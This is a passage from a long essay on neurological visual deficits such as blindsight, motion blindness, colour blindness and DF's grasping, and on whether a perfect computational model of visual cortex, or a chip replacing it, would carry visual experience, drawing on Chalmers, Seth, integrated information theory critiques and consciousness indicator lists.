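A closer model would include a weaker path from an LGN stage directly to V5. Researchers could train the whole network with V1 in place, using one output to classify the direction of movement and another to indicate whether a stimulus was present, then remove V1 and leave the other connections unchanged. If Ko and Lau are right about outdated standards, the network should still classify direction fairly well but usually indicate that no stimulus was present, even though no one built in a separate self-model.

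Patients' mistakes would be a stricter test of these networks than patients' successes. *Relating Blindsight and AI* (Bensemann, Bao and colleagues, 2021) collects many of these mistakes. Patients can judge which way a single spot moves but not the overall direction of many dots that move partly at random. Some can identify a triangle but not say whether it points up or down. They locate a light more accurately by pointing at it than by moving their eyes to it.

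Patients' failure with many dots would be particularly hard to reproduce. V5 neurons normally combine the movement of many dots well, both in the brain and in Simoncelli and Heeger's model. If the bypass only delivered a weaker copy of the usual signals to a normal V5, the network would probably succeed at this task, unlike the patients. The bypass would need to lose particular kinds of information, and recordings from the LGN cells that project to V5 could suggest which.

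Bensemann and colleagues assume that artificial networks have no visual experience, and treat the difference between blindsight and normal sight as a clue to what experience adds to performance. They suggest that AI systems could gain similar benefits from better ways of selecting visual information and sharing it between tasks. But damage to V1 removes much visual information as well as experience, so the poorer performance of people with blindsight may not result from the missing experience.

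### Good judges that see nothing

Pasquali and colleagues consider it obvious that none of their networks is conscious, and Phua says the same of the agents. The networks therefore had no experience of even the clear patterns, so noise changed their bets without taking any experience away.

The models show that a little noise, an outdated threshold or a missing connection is enough to separate answering correctly from judging one's answers, even in a very simple system. GY's poor betting is therefore not evidence that the brain has a faculty of awareness separate from ordinary processing. Self-monitoring is also useful in engineering. A study in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) found that adding a second network helped artificial agents learn, particularly in complex environments.

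Whether GY's betting reveals anything about his experience depends on how closely self-assessment and seeing are connected. *Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness* argues that bets measure only what people know about their own decisions. A person can see a ball clearly and still have little idea whether they judged its speed correctly. Pasquali and colleagues, who favour a higher-order theory, believe that sensitivity to one's own internal states is part of what being conscious means. But they think a simple representation of one's own accuracy stays unconscious unless the system builds further representations on top of it, and their networks don't do this.

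Ko and Lau's model also does not settle Phillips's dispute with Michel and Lau, because the calculation gives 2 per cent whether the outdated threshold is the one for reporting a stimulus or the one for experiencing it.

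## What remains when sight, or one part of it, is lost

People with blindsight lose sight in one part of the visual field and usually see normally elsewhere. Damage beyond V1 can instead take away a single aspect of vision, such as motion, colour or shape, and leave most of the others.

### A world without movement

In October 1978 a woman known as LM suffered bleeding on both sides of her brain, after which she could no longer see things move. Her neurologist was unsure whether her complaints were partly psychological, and in 1980 he referred her to the psychologist Josef Zihl in Munich. Zihl and Heywood (2015), in *The contribution of LM to the neuroscience of movement vision*, quote her as saying that "people, dogs, and cars appear restless, are suddenly here and then there". Tea looked frozen as she poured it, like a glacier. She avoided looking at people's faces in conversation, because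 their lips seemed to jump up and down and she could not follow what they were saying.

LM saw stationary things clearly, in normal colours and at the right distance, and recognised them immediately. Tests found no other visual problem that could explain the loss. She learned to manage with the abilities she had kept. For example, she judged the distance from the tea to the rim of the cup and stopped pouring about a centimetre below it. Writing took her 26 seconds with her eyes open but only 4 with them closed, because the sight of her moving hand disturbed her.

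LM could still perceive some motion. When Zihl showed her a stimulus moving at 2 to 20 degrees per second, she reported motion less often as the speed increased. *Akinetopsia* (Browne, Krabbendam and Blom, 2025) suggests that direction-selective neurons in V1 and V2 may have supported what remained. This fits the finding that V1 neurons respond best to slower speeds than V5 neurons do. LM could also perceive some complex movements normally, such as a person walking in the dark with small lights attached to the joints.

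The damage extended beyond V5, so we cannot tell from her case alone whether losing V5 caused the problem. But monkeys without V5 had very similar impairments, and Browne and colleagues collected 27 cases in which people briefly stopped perceiving motion when researchers stimulated V5. Normal activity in V5 therefore seems necessary for most visual experience of motion, at least at higher speeds.

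The same may not apply to motion that people feel. Kurt Goldstein and Adhémar Gelb studied an earlier patient who saw moving objects only in successive positions but had a normal impression of movement through touch. His visual field was also severely restricted, which makes his case harder to interpret than LM's.

### Edges without colour

Damage to the underside of the occipital and temporal lobes, in and around human V4, can take away colour vision. *Color Vision Deficits* (Bartolomeo, 2021) describes an amateur painter, Madame D, who complained of seeing the world in shades of grey after strokes on both sides of the brain.

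A former police cadet known as MS has an unusually complete loss of colour vision, which followed a brain infection when he was 22. Zihl and Heywood, in *The contribution of single case studies to the neuroscience of vision*, report that he did no better than chance when arranging coloured chips in order. Shown two red patches and a green one of equal brightness, he cannot pick the odd one out. But he can see the border when a red patch lies directly on a green background.

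MS can also see which way red and green stripes move. The researchers shifted the stripes by a quarter of a cycle at a time, which put each new border exactly halfway between two old ones. Someone who saw only the borders could not have told whether the stripes had moved left or right, so MS's brain had to use information about which side of each border was red. He therefore consciously saw edges and movement that depended on differences in colour, without experiencing the colours.

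MS's brain evidently still processes differences in colour in ways that don't depend on magnocellular signals. These signals can mark a border between two colours without indicating what the colours are, but MS still saw the borders when the researchers added rapid changes in brightness that should have swamped the signals.

It is hard to know how the world looks to him. He avoids the names of colours and the words "black", "white" and "grey", and he seems mystified when asked to describe a single surface. He is more willing to say which of two surfaces is brighter. His experience may therefore not resemble a black-and-white film, though other patients describe a grey world.

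These losses are also less specific than they first appear. MS cannot recognise objects or faces by sight, and he is blind in the left half of the scene. *Behavioral deficits and cortical damage loci in cerebral achromatopsia*, a 2006 meta-analysis of 92 cases, found that almost all the patients tested for spatial vision had lost some of it too. The region where their injuries overlapped is probably one important stage among several in colour perception.

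Some patients who no longer see colour can still say from memory whether cherries or strawberries are a darker red. Bartolomeo takes this as evidence that they can visualise colours. But people with aphantasia can answer the same question while reporting no image, so a correct answer may reflect only factual knowledge. *On the Bodily Basis of Human Cognition* describes another painter, who lost colour in his imagination and dreams as well as his sight.

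### Shape for the hand

A patient known as DF inspired Goodale and Milner's distinction between vision for perception and vision for action. In 1988, when she was 34, carbon monoxide from a water heater damaged her brain. She could still see colours and textures but could not identify even simple geometric shapes by sight (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014, *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*).

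In the best-known test, DF faced a disc with a slot that the researchers set at different angles. She could not describe the angle. She also could not match it by turning a card in her hand while keeping her arm still, so her difficulty was not just with words. But when she reached to post the card through the slot, her hand began to turn the right way as soon as it moved. She also opened her finger and thumb by a suitable amount when picking up blocks whose widths she could not tell apart.

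This ability had limits. If DF waited two seconds after a block had gone from view, her grip no longer matched its width, whereas healthy people's grip still did after 30 seconds. Milner (2017), in *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?*, describes another test, in which DF tried to post a T-shaped object through a T-shaped hole. She succeeded about half the time, and nearly all her errors were off by about 90 degrees. Her hand seemed to follow the angle of one edge but not the arrangement of both.

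Thomas Schenk argued that DF needed touch to compensate for her poor vision. He used a mirror to show her a block in a place where there was nothing to grasp, and her grip stopped matching its width. Whitwell and colleagues reply that people reaching for a block they can't touch are only pretending to grasp it, which relies on conscious perception of shape. They point out that when healthy people did the mirror task, their grip resembled the one they used to show how wide a block looked.

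Schenk also questioned the division between perception and action. According to *Sharing the World*, he found that DF could judge which dot was nearer to her finger but not which was nearer to a cross. The damage may therefore have spared her perception of where things are relative to her body, including some that she can report. Her dorsal stream is also damaged, and later comparisons found that some of her actions are slightly impaired. But the gap between what she can do and what she can report is still far larger than in healthy people. A network that guides a robot's hand to a slot may thus reproduce something that DF's brain does without her experiencing the slot's angle.

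Damage to the parietal lobes on both sides can have roughly the opposite effect. People with Bálint's syndrome can recognise an object in front of them but cannot tell where it is or see anything else in the scene. Rafal (2024), in *Seeing without a Scene*, quotes an account of a woman who saw a film character reel across the room, apparently after a punch from a character she had never seen. Such patients are a problem for Aleksander's theory that conscious sight depends on activity representing where things are. He could reply that their brains still represent the object's place in a form they cannot use.

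### Dreams, space and colour in people born blind

People born blind are conscious, and their experience shows how much of mental life can develop without sight. For *The sensory construction of dreams and nightmare frequency* (2014), 11 people born blind, 14 who lost their sight later and 25 sighted people filled in a questionnaire about their dreams every morning for four weeks. According to National Geographic's *How the Blind Dream* (2014), every sighted participant reported a visual impression at least once, but nobody who had been totally blind since birth did. The people born blind reported more sounds, touches, tastes and smells than the sighted did. Those who lost their sight later had less clear and less colourful visual impressions the longer they had been blind.

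Other researchers think some people born blind do dream in images, but the evidence is weak. *Mental Imagery in Dreams of Congenitally Blind People* examined 180 dream reports from seven people and found some visual imagery. *Visuo-spatial imagery in dreams of congenitally and early blind* (Ilic, Bertani and colleagues, 2023) also cites people born blind who drew scenes from their dreams about as accurately as sighted people did. But someone can draw a room they know only by touch, and blind people pick up visual words from the people around them. One participant described in the review as having visual dreams had lost his sight at four, so he may have been remembering images.

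Spatial thought does not need visual images. To remember which squares of a grid are filled, a sighted person might picture the grid, while a blind person might remember "second column, third row". In one study that Ilic and colleagues review, all 27 sighted people used a visual strategy and nine of the ten people blind from an early age used coordinates, but the groups performed similarly. *Spatial Language Processing in the Blind* describes a brain-scanning study in which blind and sighted people used different strategies for such a task but activated similar parietal and occipital areas. Activity in the same areas therefore does not guarantee the same kind of experience.

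Blindness affects performance on some tasks. People born blind had trouble imagining objects hidden behind others, and people blind from an early age did worse than sighted people on one test of spatial imagery. But in another study, people born blind were better than sighted people at drawing two routes they had just learned to walk.

Many blind people also know a good deal about colour. According to *Consensus Paper*, they know that red is closer to orange than to green and can infer why objects have the colours they do. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from an early age feel that red is heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though less strongly. They presumably learned these associations from language.

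This knowledge has gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* cites a study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. MS can see edges that depend on colours he cannot experience, and a person born blind can reason about colours, but neither ability amounts to an experience of red.

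### What the visual cortex does without sight

The visual cortex of people born blind remains active. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that V5 and its neighbours respond to movement that blind people hear or feel. Areas that respond most to faces in sighted people can respond when a blind person touches a face. In *Crossmodal Recruitment of the Ventral Visual Stream in Congenital Blindness*, people learned to recognise shapes from patterns of stimulation on the tongue, which activated the ventral stream.

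On one account, these areas keep their functions but take their information from other senses. V5 would process movement whether a ball is seen rolling across a lawn or felt rolling across a palm. A region's built-in circuits and its connections with the rest of the brain would determine what it does.

This explanation fits less well with the finding that the visual cortex of people born blind also responds to language and mathematics. It responds more strongly to spoken sentences with more complex grammar, and people with stronger responses do better on grammar tests. A competing account therefore holds that the young cortex can take on many functions. Without signals from the eyes, signals from areas that handle language or reasoning would come to dominate, and the visual cortex would develop similar functions.

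Xiao and colleagues describe a stricter standard, held by sceptics, under which the cortex has reorganised only if an area receives a new kind of input and performs a new computation, and the rest of the brain uses the result for a new function. Existing connections that normally have little effect might instead simply become stronger. Xiao and colleagues find the standard reasonable but doubt that stronger connections alone can explain the responses to grammar and difficult sums.

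Studies of infants suggest that at least some of the relevant connections exist from birth. *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* compared 475 infants with 30 blind and 50 sighted adults. In infants and blind adults, activity in the visual areas beyond V1 rose and fell more closely with activity in the prefrontal cortex than with activity in areas for hearing, touch and movement. Sighted adults showed the reverse. Sight seems to change the infant pattern, while much of it remains in blind people. This makes it less likely that entirely new pathways have to form in blindness, but it does not show what the visual cortex does with the signals.

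Brain structure gives similarly indirect evidence. The Max Planck Society's *The brains of blind people reorganize themselves* (2026) reports that the visual cortex of blind people looks thicker on scans, apparently because it contains less myelin, the fatty coating that speeds up nerve signals. According to the German science news service idw, the researchers point out that language and memory areas in sighted people also have relatively little myelin. This fits the idea that the visual cortex takes on new functions in blind people, but a lack of visual signals could also reduce myelin directly.

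Tomasello, Wennekers and colleagues (2019), in *Visual cortex recruitment during language processing in blind individuals*, used an artificial network that modelled frontal, temporal and occipital areas to simulate learning the meanings of words with and without visual input. Connections between units became stronger when both units were active together. Without visual input, the circuits for words spread further into the visual areas. This simple learning rule may therefore be enough to recruit the visual cortex for language, although the model does not show that blind people's brains learn this way.

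Some functions also seem to survive a temporary loss of vision. UCLouvain's *Learning to see after being born blind* describes adults who were born with cataracts and had surgery as babies. The part of their visual cortex that handles fine detail remained altered, but areas at later stages of visual processing, which recognise faces, objects and words, worked almost normally. The visual cortex may be able to keep or recover its visual functions if sight arrives early enough, even if it would have taken on other functions without sight.

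### Accounts by deafblind people

Helen Keller's memoirs are the best-known account of life without sight or hearing. She lost both at 19 months, and in *The World I Live In* (1908) she described a rich experience of textures, smells and vibrations.

Keller wrote that before her teacher came, when she was six, "I did not know that I am." In the same chapter she recalled having felt anger, satisfaction and desire, so she seems to have meant that she had lacked a concept of herself before she learned language, not that she had been unconscious.

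Even this interpretation depends on memories that she wrote down about twenty years later, after she had learned how other people describe their minds. She had also been able to see and hear as a baby. People who are born deafblind and never learn a language cannot write such accounts, so memoirs cannot show exactly what their experience is like. This gap in the evidence is no reason to doubt that they are conscious.

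### Patients who insist that they see

People with Anton syndrome are blind, usually because of damage to the occipital lobes on both sides, but insist they can see. They may walk into furniture and blame the lighting, or confidently describe a visitor's clothes and get them wrong. In the 1890s, the Austrian neurologist Gabriel Anton described patients who were unaware of their blindness.

A patient might mistake vivid mental images for sight, and so have a visual experience that the eyes did not cause. Or the patient might have no visual experience, only a false belief that they are seeing. The patient would say much the same thing in either case.

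People who lose colour vision are sometimes unaware of the loss too. Zihl and Heywood describe a stroke patient who at first did not notice that he had lost colour vision, and who complained more as it returned. Some of the cortex that supports an experience may therefore also be needed to notice that the experience is missing. This could explain why patients with Anton syndrome do not notice that they are blind, but not why they describe things that are not there.

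Patients with blindsight may deny a faint experience that they actually have, while those with Anton syndrome may report one that they lack. On some higher-order theories, a patient who represents themselves as seeing does have a visual experience. On other theories, the patient is wrong.

### Vision as one part of consciousness

People who have never been able to see still feel pain, hear music and make plans, so consciousness does not require sight. A model that reproduces only visual processing leaves out these experiences and therefore cannot be a model of consciousness in general, however accurately it predicts the responses of V4 or IT.

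People can be conscious without sight, or without part of it, but visual activity alone might still be enough for a conscious state. To test this, researchers would need a case in which visual activity continued while hearing, touch, memory, emotion and bodily feeling were all absent. None of these patients comes close to that. LM could hear and feel, DF remembered the size of an orange, and most people born blind have every other sense.

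The cases also cannot show that the other parts of mental life are dispensable. A four-legged table may stand with any one leg missing, but not with all four missing. Consciousness might survive the loss of sight, or of hearing, and still depend on some sense of the body or some form of memory. Someone who claims that a vision-only model is conscious would have to argue that it needs none of these, and ruling out consciousness in such a model would require showing that at least one of them is necessary.

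Blindness does not show that people can be conscious without an extrastriate cortex, because people whose eyes have never worked usually still have one, and it responds to touch, sound and language. Patients with damage to the visual cortex provide more relevant evidence, but their injuries usually spare some extrastriate areas. LM, MS and DF each remained conscious without particular areas, but their cases do not establish what would happen if a person lost all of them.

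Blind people's use of the visual cortex also makes it less clear what kind of experience a model of that cortex could explain. In 2006 Ron Kupers and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to the visual cortex of blind people who had trained with a device that presents patterns on the tongue, and the pulses made some of them feel sensations on the tongue. If V5 processes felt movement in blind people and seen movement in sighted people, reproducing its calculations would not be enough to tell whether any resulting experience was visual. A modeller would also have to consider where the signals come from, what the rest of the brain does with them, or both.

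## Whether copying a function copies the experience

Suppose that modellers one day build a program that takes in any film and predicts the responses of every neuron in one woman's V4, V5 and IT, up to the noise ceiling. For a film of a red ball rolling across a lawn, the program calculates a number for each neuron that matches its average response at each moment. No such model exists, but imagining one lets us set aside the question of accuracy and ask whether copying the responses would also copy the experience.

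Researchers could run this perfect model alone on an ordinary computer, with a film as input and a list of firing rates as output. Or engineers could build it into a chip that replaces the woman's own V4, V5 and IT. The chip would receive the signals those areas used to receive from the rest of her brain, and send the signals they used to send.

The chip has to reproduce the effects of attention and expectation, which a model can leave out and still reach the noise ceiling. A chip that ignored attention would send the same signals whether or not she was looking for the ball, and she might well notice something odd. Suppose the chip also responds to feedback and reproduces the outgoing signals exactly. It might still work quite differently inside, because many different networks can produce the same outputs.

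### Replacing neurons one at a time

Functionalists hold that mental states depend on what the parts of a system do and how they affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), Chalmers defends a version he calls the principle of organizational invariance, according to which, if a system has conscious experiences, any system with the same functional organisation at a fine enough level of detail has the same experiences. A system's functional organisation consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and the way each part's next state depends on the other parts and on the input.

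Chalmers imagines surgeons gradually replacing a brain's neurons with silicon parts that do the same job. Applied to the woman's visual areas, the argument runs as follows:

1. Assume that once silicon has replaced all the neurons, she no longer experiences red when she looks at the ball.
2. Replace one neuron at a time. Each silicon part sends the same signals as the neuron it replaces, so at every stage she behaves as before and says that the ball is bright red.
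3. Her experience of red must either vanish at a single step or fade gradually.
4. If it vanishes at a single step, swapping one neuron back and forth would switch the redness on and off. Chalmers finds this hard to believe, because no known fundamental law contains such jumps.
5. If it fades, there is a stage at which she sees a dull pink and sincerely insists that it is bright red. She is rational and paying attention, yet she is badly wrong about her own experience.
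6. It is more plausible that her experience never changes, so the assumption in step 1 is probably false.

Chalmers also imagines keeping both the neurons and the silicon, with a switch that connects one or the other to the rest of the brain. If the silicon produced an experience of blue, flipping the switch would change the colour she experiences when looking at the ball, without her noticing. This version is closer to the imagined chip, which replaces part of the brain all at once.

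The philosopher John Searle described a different outcome, which Chalmers quotes. The patient realises that she is "going totally blind" and wants to cry out, but hears her own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers replies that her alarm would have to correspond to something in her brain, but the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before. This is a good answer to Searle's story, though she might still have lost the experience without realising it.

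Patients with Anton syndrome seem to make a mistake of this kind. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired, whereas the woman's is not. Schwitzgebel (2010) raises a harder objection in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*. If the front of the brain receives the same signals as before, introspection could miss a real change in experience. The chip would create this situation. If visual experience depends on the back of the cortex and judgements about it depend on the front, being rational and attentive would not help her notice the loss. Chalmers's argument is therefore most persuasive to people who already expect judgements about experience to match the experience itself.

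### A working part outside the whole

The principle of organizational invariance applies to a system that is already conscious. With the chip in place, the woman has the same organisation as before, so the principle implies that she still sees the ball. The model running alone has at most the organisation of her V4, V5 and IT. Unless those areas would be conscious by themselves, the principle gives no reason to think the model is conscious. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) doubt that activity in visual areas kept alive outside the body would be enough for consciousness.

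A functionalist can therefore believe that the chip preserves the woman's sight but that the same calculations would not produce sight on their own, just as a replacement gearbox lets a car drive but can't drive by itself. Functionalists who think, like Zeki or Lamme, that experience can arise within the visual areas have more reason to take seriously the possibility that the isolated model has experiences.

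Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley developed a version of functionalism that makes the need for other parts explicit. They describe a mind as a virtual machine, a set of running processes that affect one another. In a spreadsheet, for example, changing one cell changes the total, although no physical component of the computer is a cell. In 2003 they proposed that a machine could develop something like people's idea of qualia, the felt qualities of experience, if it monitored its own intermediate sensory states and formed its own categories for them. These categories would be hard to explain to anyone else because their meaning would depend on states inside that one machine.

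Some philosophers deny that qualia exist, arguing that nothing could be as private, indescribable and immediately known as qualia are meant to be. Chrisley and Sloman (2016) point out that people rarely justify this inference. Qualia might exist but lack some of the properties that philosophers have attributed to them.

On Sloman and Chrisley's account, the perfect model would supply sensory states but nothing to monitor them. The woman's brain could still monitor them after the operation, at least if the monitoring relies only on signals that leave the three areas. If it depends on details inside those areas, the chip would have to copy those details too.

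### Simulated rain and living neurons

In 1980 Searle pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave people drenched. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) develops the point, arguing that simulating a process is certain to produce the process itself only if the process is a computation. Aleksander's comparison of sensations with a calculator's sums therefore depends on sensations being computations. The perfect model cannot show whether seeing is a computation, because its predictions would be equally accurate either way.

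Seth doubts that anyone could separate what neurons do from what they are made of. Some neurons release nitric oxide, which passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. Neurons may also fire partly to stop harmful chemicals from building up inside them, so a spike could both carry a signal and help maintain the cell. Engineers design computers so that the same software runs on different hardware, but nothing in evolution required the brain's signals to be separate from its chemistry.

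These facts may make the chip impossible to build. Chalmers anticipated this and replied that if silicon cannot do what neurons do, a silicon brain would not have the same organisation, so the principle would not apply to it. Seth thinks it is hard to learn about the actual world by imagining something we have good reason to think cannot exist. Both points are reasonable, and experiments could test part of the disagreement. Seth describes measures of whether knowing a system's small-scale details improves predictions of its large-scale behaviour. If molecular details did not help to predict the signals that V4 sends to other areas, a chip could leave them out. A model that reached the noise ceiling would not show whether these details help, because the variation it left unexplained could come from attention, chemistry or chance.

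Seth's own view, biological naturalism, is that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He suggests that the brain's ability to predict sensory signals may have evolved mainly to regulate the body and keep it alive, and that all conscious perception depends on this. Living cells also continually rebuild themselves, which computers don't do. On this view, the model running alone would have no visual experience, however accurate it was. The woman would still be alive after the operation and presumably conscious, but biological naturalism doesn't settle whether she would still experience the ball's colour and movement.

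Seth's critics doubt that consciousness is limited to living systems. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems, in which case engineers might be able to build machines that have them. *Diverse Intelligence* points to hybrids of evolved and engineered material, and argues that anyone is very unlikely to find convincing limits on what conscious systems can be made of. The woman with the chip would be one of these hybrids.

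### A chip without loops

In integrated information theory, consciousness also depends on the physical machine and not the program it runs, so an ordinary computer running the perfect model would be no more likely to be conscious than one running a spreadsheet. The woman might therefore see as before if the chip's physical parts influenced one another as the neurons had, but with an ordinary processor she could lose much of her visual experience and still describe the ball.

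Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, object that no experiment could support such a claim. Their argument relies on unrolling. Imagine two versions of the chip. The looped chip has a part for every neuron and the same connections in both directions. In the unrolled chip, signals only travel forward, through many more layers, but the rest of the brain receives the same signals from it. Suppose that it has enough layers to last for a day of tests. The argument has four premises:

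1. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements that ultimately rely on people's reports.
2. For every recurrent network there is a feedforward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two such networks unless it examines their internal workings.
4. Scientists cannot decide in advance which internal activity indicates consciousness, because that is what they are trying to find out.

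Supporters of a theory that consciousness requires loops would give up the theory if they accepted that the woman sees with the unrolled chip. They could insist that she sees only with the looped one, but no experiment could support them, because she says the same things with both. Doerig and colleagues conclude that such theories are "either false or outside the realm of science". Their own example is an implant that replaces the brain's sound-processing areas. They acknowledge that those areas may not be separable from the rest of the brain, but argue that the same reasoning would apply to an entire unrolled brain.

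A network can also gain loops without changing what it does. Suppose that a feedforward network's early layers carry out a function *f* and its later layers a function *h*, so its output for input *x* is *h*(*f*(*x*)). An engineer inserts a device with many loops, *g*, followed by a feedforward network, *g*⁻¹, that undoes whatever *g* did:

*h*(*g*⁻¹(*g*(*f*(*x*)))) = *h*(*f*(*x*))

If *g* turns a 3 into a 7, *g*⁻¹ turns the 7 back into a 3, and the output stays the same. But Φ, integrated information theory's measure of integration, is zero for the original network and can be as high as the engineer likes for the new one. According to the theory, adding *g* and *g*⁻¹ could therefore make an unconscious system highly conscious without changing its behaviour.

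Lamme's theory seems to face the same objection, but Lamme told Butlin and colleagues that it could be interpreted as requiring only algorithmic recurrence. A system has algorithmic recurrence if it applies the same operations repeatedly, either by using one layer many times or by using many identical layers once each. Both the unrolled chip and a program on an ordinary computer would then meet the requirement. Global workspace theory avoids the objection if it requires only that information be available to many systems, however they are wired. Doerig and colleagues sketch a feedforward workspace that keeps information available by copying it from layer to layer.

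Critics have mainly attacked the fourth premise. Researchers could use reports from healthy people to learn which brain activity accompanies experience, then apply that knowledge where reports are missing or misleading. SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) discusses a reply that defends this use of knowledge about a person's internal structure and accuses Doerig and colleagues of assuming functionalism from the start. Taken strictly, the four premises would also count against almost every other theory of consciousness, which suggests that at least one of them is too strong.

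Without the fourth premise, researchers can test integrated information theory in people, but they still cannot solve the problem of the two chips. Every person tested so far has had a brain with loops that also performs the usual functions, so the results cannot show whether the loops or the functions matter for experience. Disabling one part of each chip would reveal which chip had loops, as in the fence example, but not which one let the woman see.

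*First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (Herzog, Schurger and Doerig, 2022) adds that integrated information theory undermines its own starting point. The theory begins from what people find in their own experience, but it implies that experience can differ from everything people say about it. Its supporters could answer that human reports are trustworthy because human brains have the right structure, and that only someone with an unrolled chip would be misled. This answer is consistent, but a person with such a chip could not discover that her own reports were untrustworthy.

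### Fourteen features

Someone who does not know which theory of consciousness is right can check a system against several. Butlin and colleagues listed 14 features that theories associate with consciousness. They assume, as a working hypothesis, that the right computations are enough for consciousness. How confident we should be that a system is conscious then depends on how closely it matches a theory, how strong the evidence for that theory is, and how likely the working hypothesis is to be true. They leave out integrated information theory because it conflicts with the hypothesis. They also avoid judging systems by behaviour alone, because a program can learn to imitate people while working very differently.

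Most of the features come from theories discussed earlier. One comes from attention schema theory, which says that consciousness depends on a simplified model that the brain builds of its own attention. Butlin and colleagues did not assess a model like the imagined one, but their list can be applied to it as it runs alone:

| Source of the feature | Feature | Does the perfect model have it? |
|---|---|---|
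| Recurrent processing | Repeated use of the same operations on visual signals | Probably, though a very deep network might match the neurons without it |
| Recurrent processing | Organised scenes, with objects in spatial relation to one another | To the extent that V4, V5 and IT represent them |
| Global workspace | Specialised systems working in parallel | Partly, but they are all visual |
| Global workspace | A workspace with limited room, and attention to select what enters | No |
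| Global workspace | Broadcasting of its contents to every system | No |
| Global workspace | Attention that can call on the systems in turn during a complex task | No |
| Higher-order | Perception affected by noise or by signals from higher levels | Only if the modellers include these |
| Higher-order | Monitoring that separates reliable perception from noise | No |
| Higher-order | Beliefs and actions guided by this monitoring | No |
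| Higher-order | Sparse, smooth coding, in which similar qualities produce similar activity | Probably, if the neurons have it |
| Attention schema | A model of the system's own attention, used to control it | No |
| Predictive processing | Predictive coding | Only if the program works this way inside |
| Agency | Learning from feedback in order to pursue goals | No |
| Embodiment | A model of how the system's outputs affect its inputs | No |

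The model clearly lacks eight of the fourteen features. Butlin and colleagues do not simply count the features, because some matter more in combination. They suggest that recurrence, parallel systems and noisy perception may do little by themselves to make consciousness more likely. On one reading of Lamme's theory, the features in the first two rows of the table would be enough for consciousness. On another, the theory covers only vision and assumes other conditions that people normally meet but the isolated model might not.

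The list does not include accuracy in predicting neurons. PredNet, a network trained to predict the next frame of a video, uses predictive coding and responds to the edges of an illusory shape that people see between cut-out discs. Butlin and colleagues take its success with video as a sign that it represents objects and their locations, though Lamme thinks the illusion requires less than a fully organised scene. PredNet would therefore do about as well on this list as the perfect model, even though it is far from predicting every neuron. Adding a workspace, monitoring and goals to a mediocre model of vision would change the assessment far more than raising the model's accuracy to the noise ceiling.

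By contrast, the woman's brain as a whole performs the same computations after the operation as before, so the method gives no reason to think she has lost her sight.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch has pointed out a weakness in using theories this way. Studies of people may show that a process is enough for consciousness in a human brain, but not how much the process can change and still be enough. This problem affects several entries in the table, such as "partly". An updated version of the method appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2025. *Can we assess consciousness in AI?* questions whether anyone can judge that a particular AI system is conscious, even if functionalism allows for conscious AI in principle.

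### What the recipient could tell her doctors

After the operation, the doctors roll a red ball across the floor and ask the woman what she sees. She says that she sees a red ball moving to the right, and that it looks the same as ever. Her report deserves more trust in general than a chatbot's claim to be conscious, because she was certainly conscious before the operation and most of her brain is unchanged. The chatbot's claim would be weak evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* explains that such systems may copy what people write about themselves, while their makers train them to deny being conscious.

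On this particular question, however, her report is no help. The chip sends the rest of her brain the same signals as before, so she would say the same thing whether or not the experience had survived. The effect of evidence on the odds is

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if she still sees) / (chance of the report if she does not).

Both chances are 1, so the odds stay the same. Someone who thought beforehand that the odds were 3 to 1 in favour of her still seeing should think the same afterwards.

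Chalmers accepts that such a report would not be proof but thinks it would be "hard to seriously dispute" as evidence. He also says there is no point in doing the experiment, because we already know what the person would say. These claims are hard to reconcile, since a result that both sides expect cannot favour either. The case for her still seeing must depend on the earlier argument that a rational person is unlikely to be so wrong about her own experience.

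Her report would show that the chip works. She can describe the ball, remember it and decide to catch it, so she has kept access consciousness of what is in front of her. Whether she has kept phenomenal consciousness is disputed. Replacing the areas on only one side of her brain and asking her to compare the two halves of the scene, as GY could, would not settle the dispute. Her comparison would depend on the same outgoing signals, so she would find no difference.

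A complaint that colours looked faded would be more informative, because it would show that the chip was not equivalent to her cortex. The engineers could then look for what they had missed, perhaps an effect of nitric oxide. Once they had corrected it, she would say that colours looked normal again. Chalmers would conclude that her experience had returned to normal, but Searle could reply that only her reports had changed.
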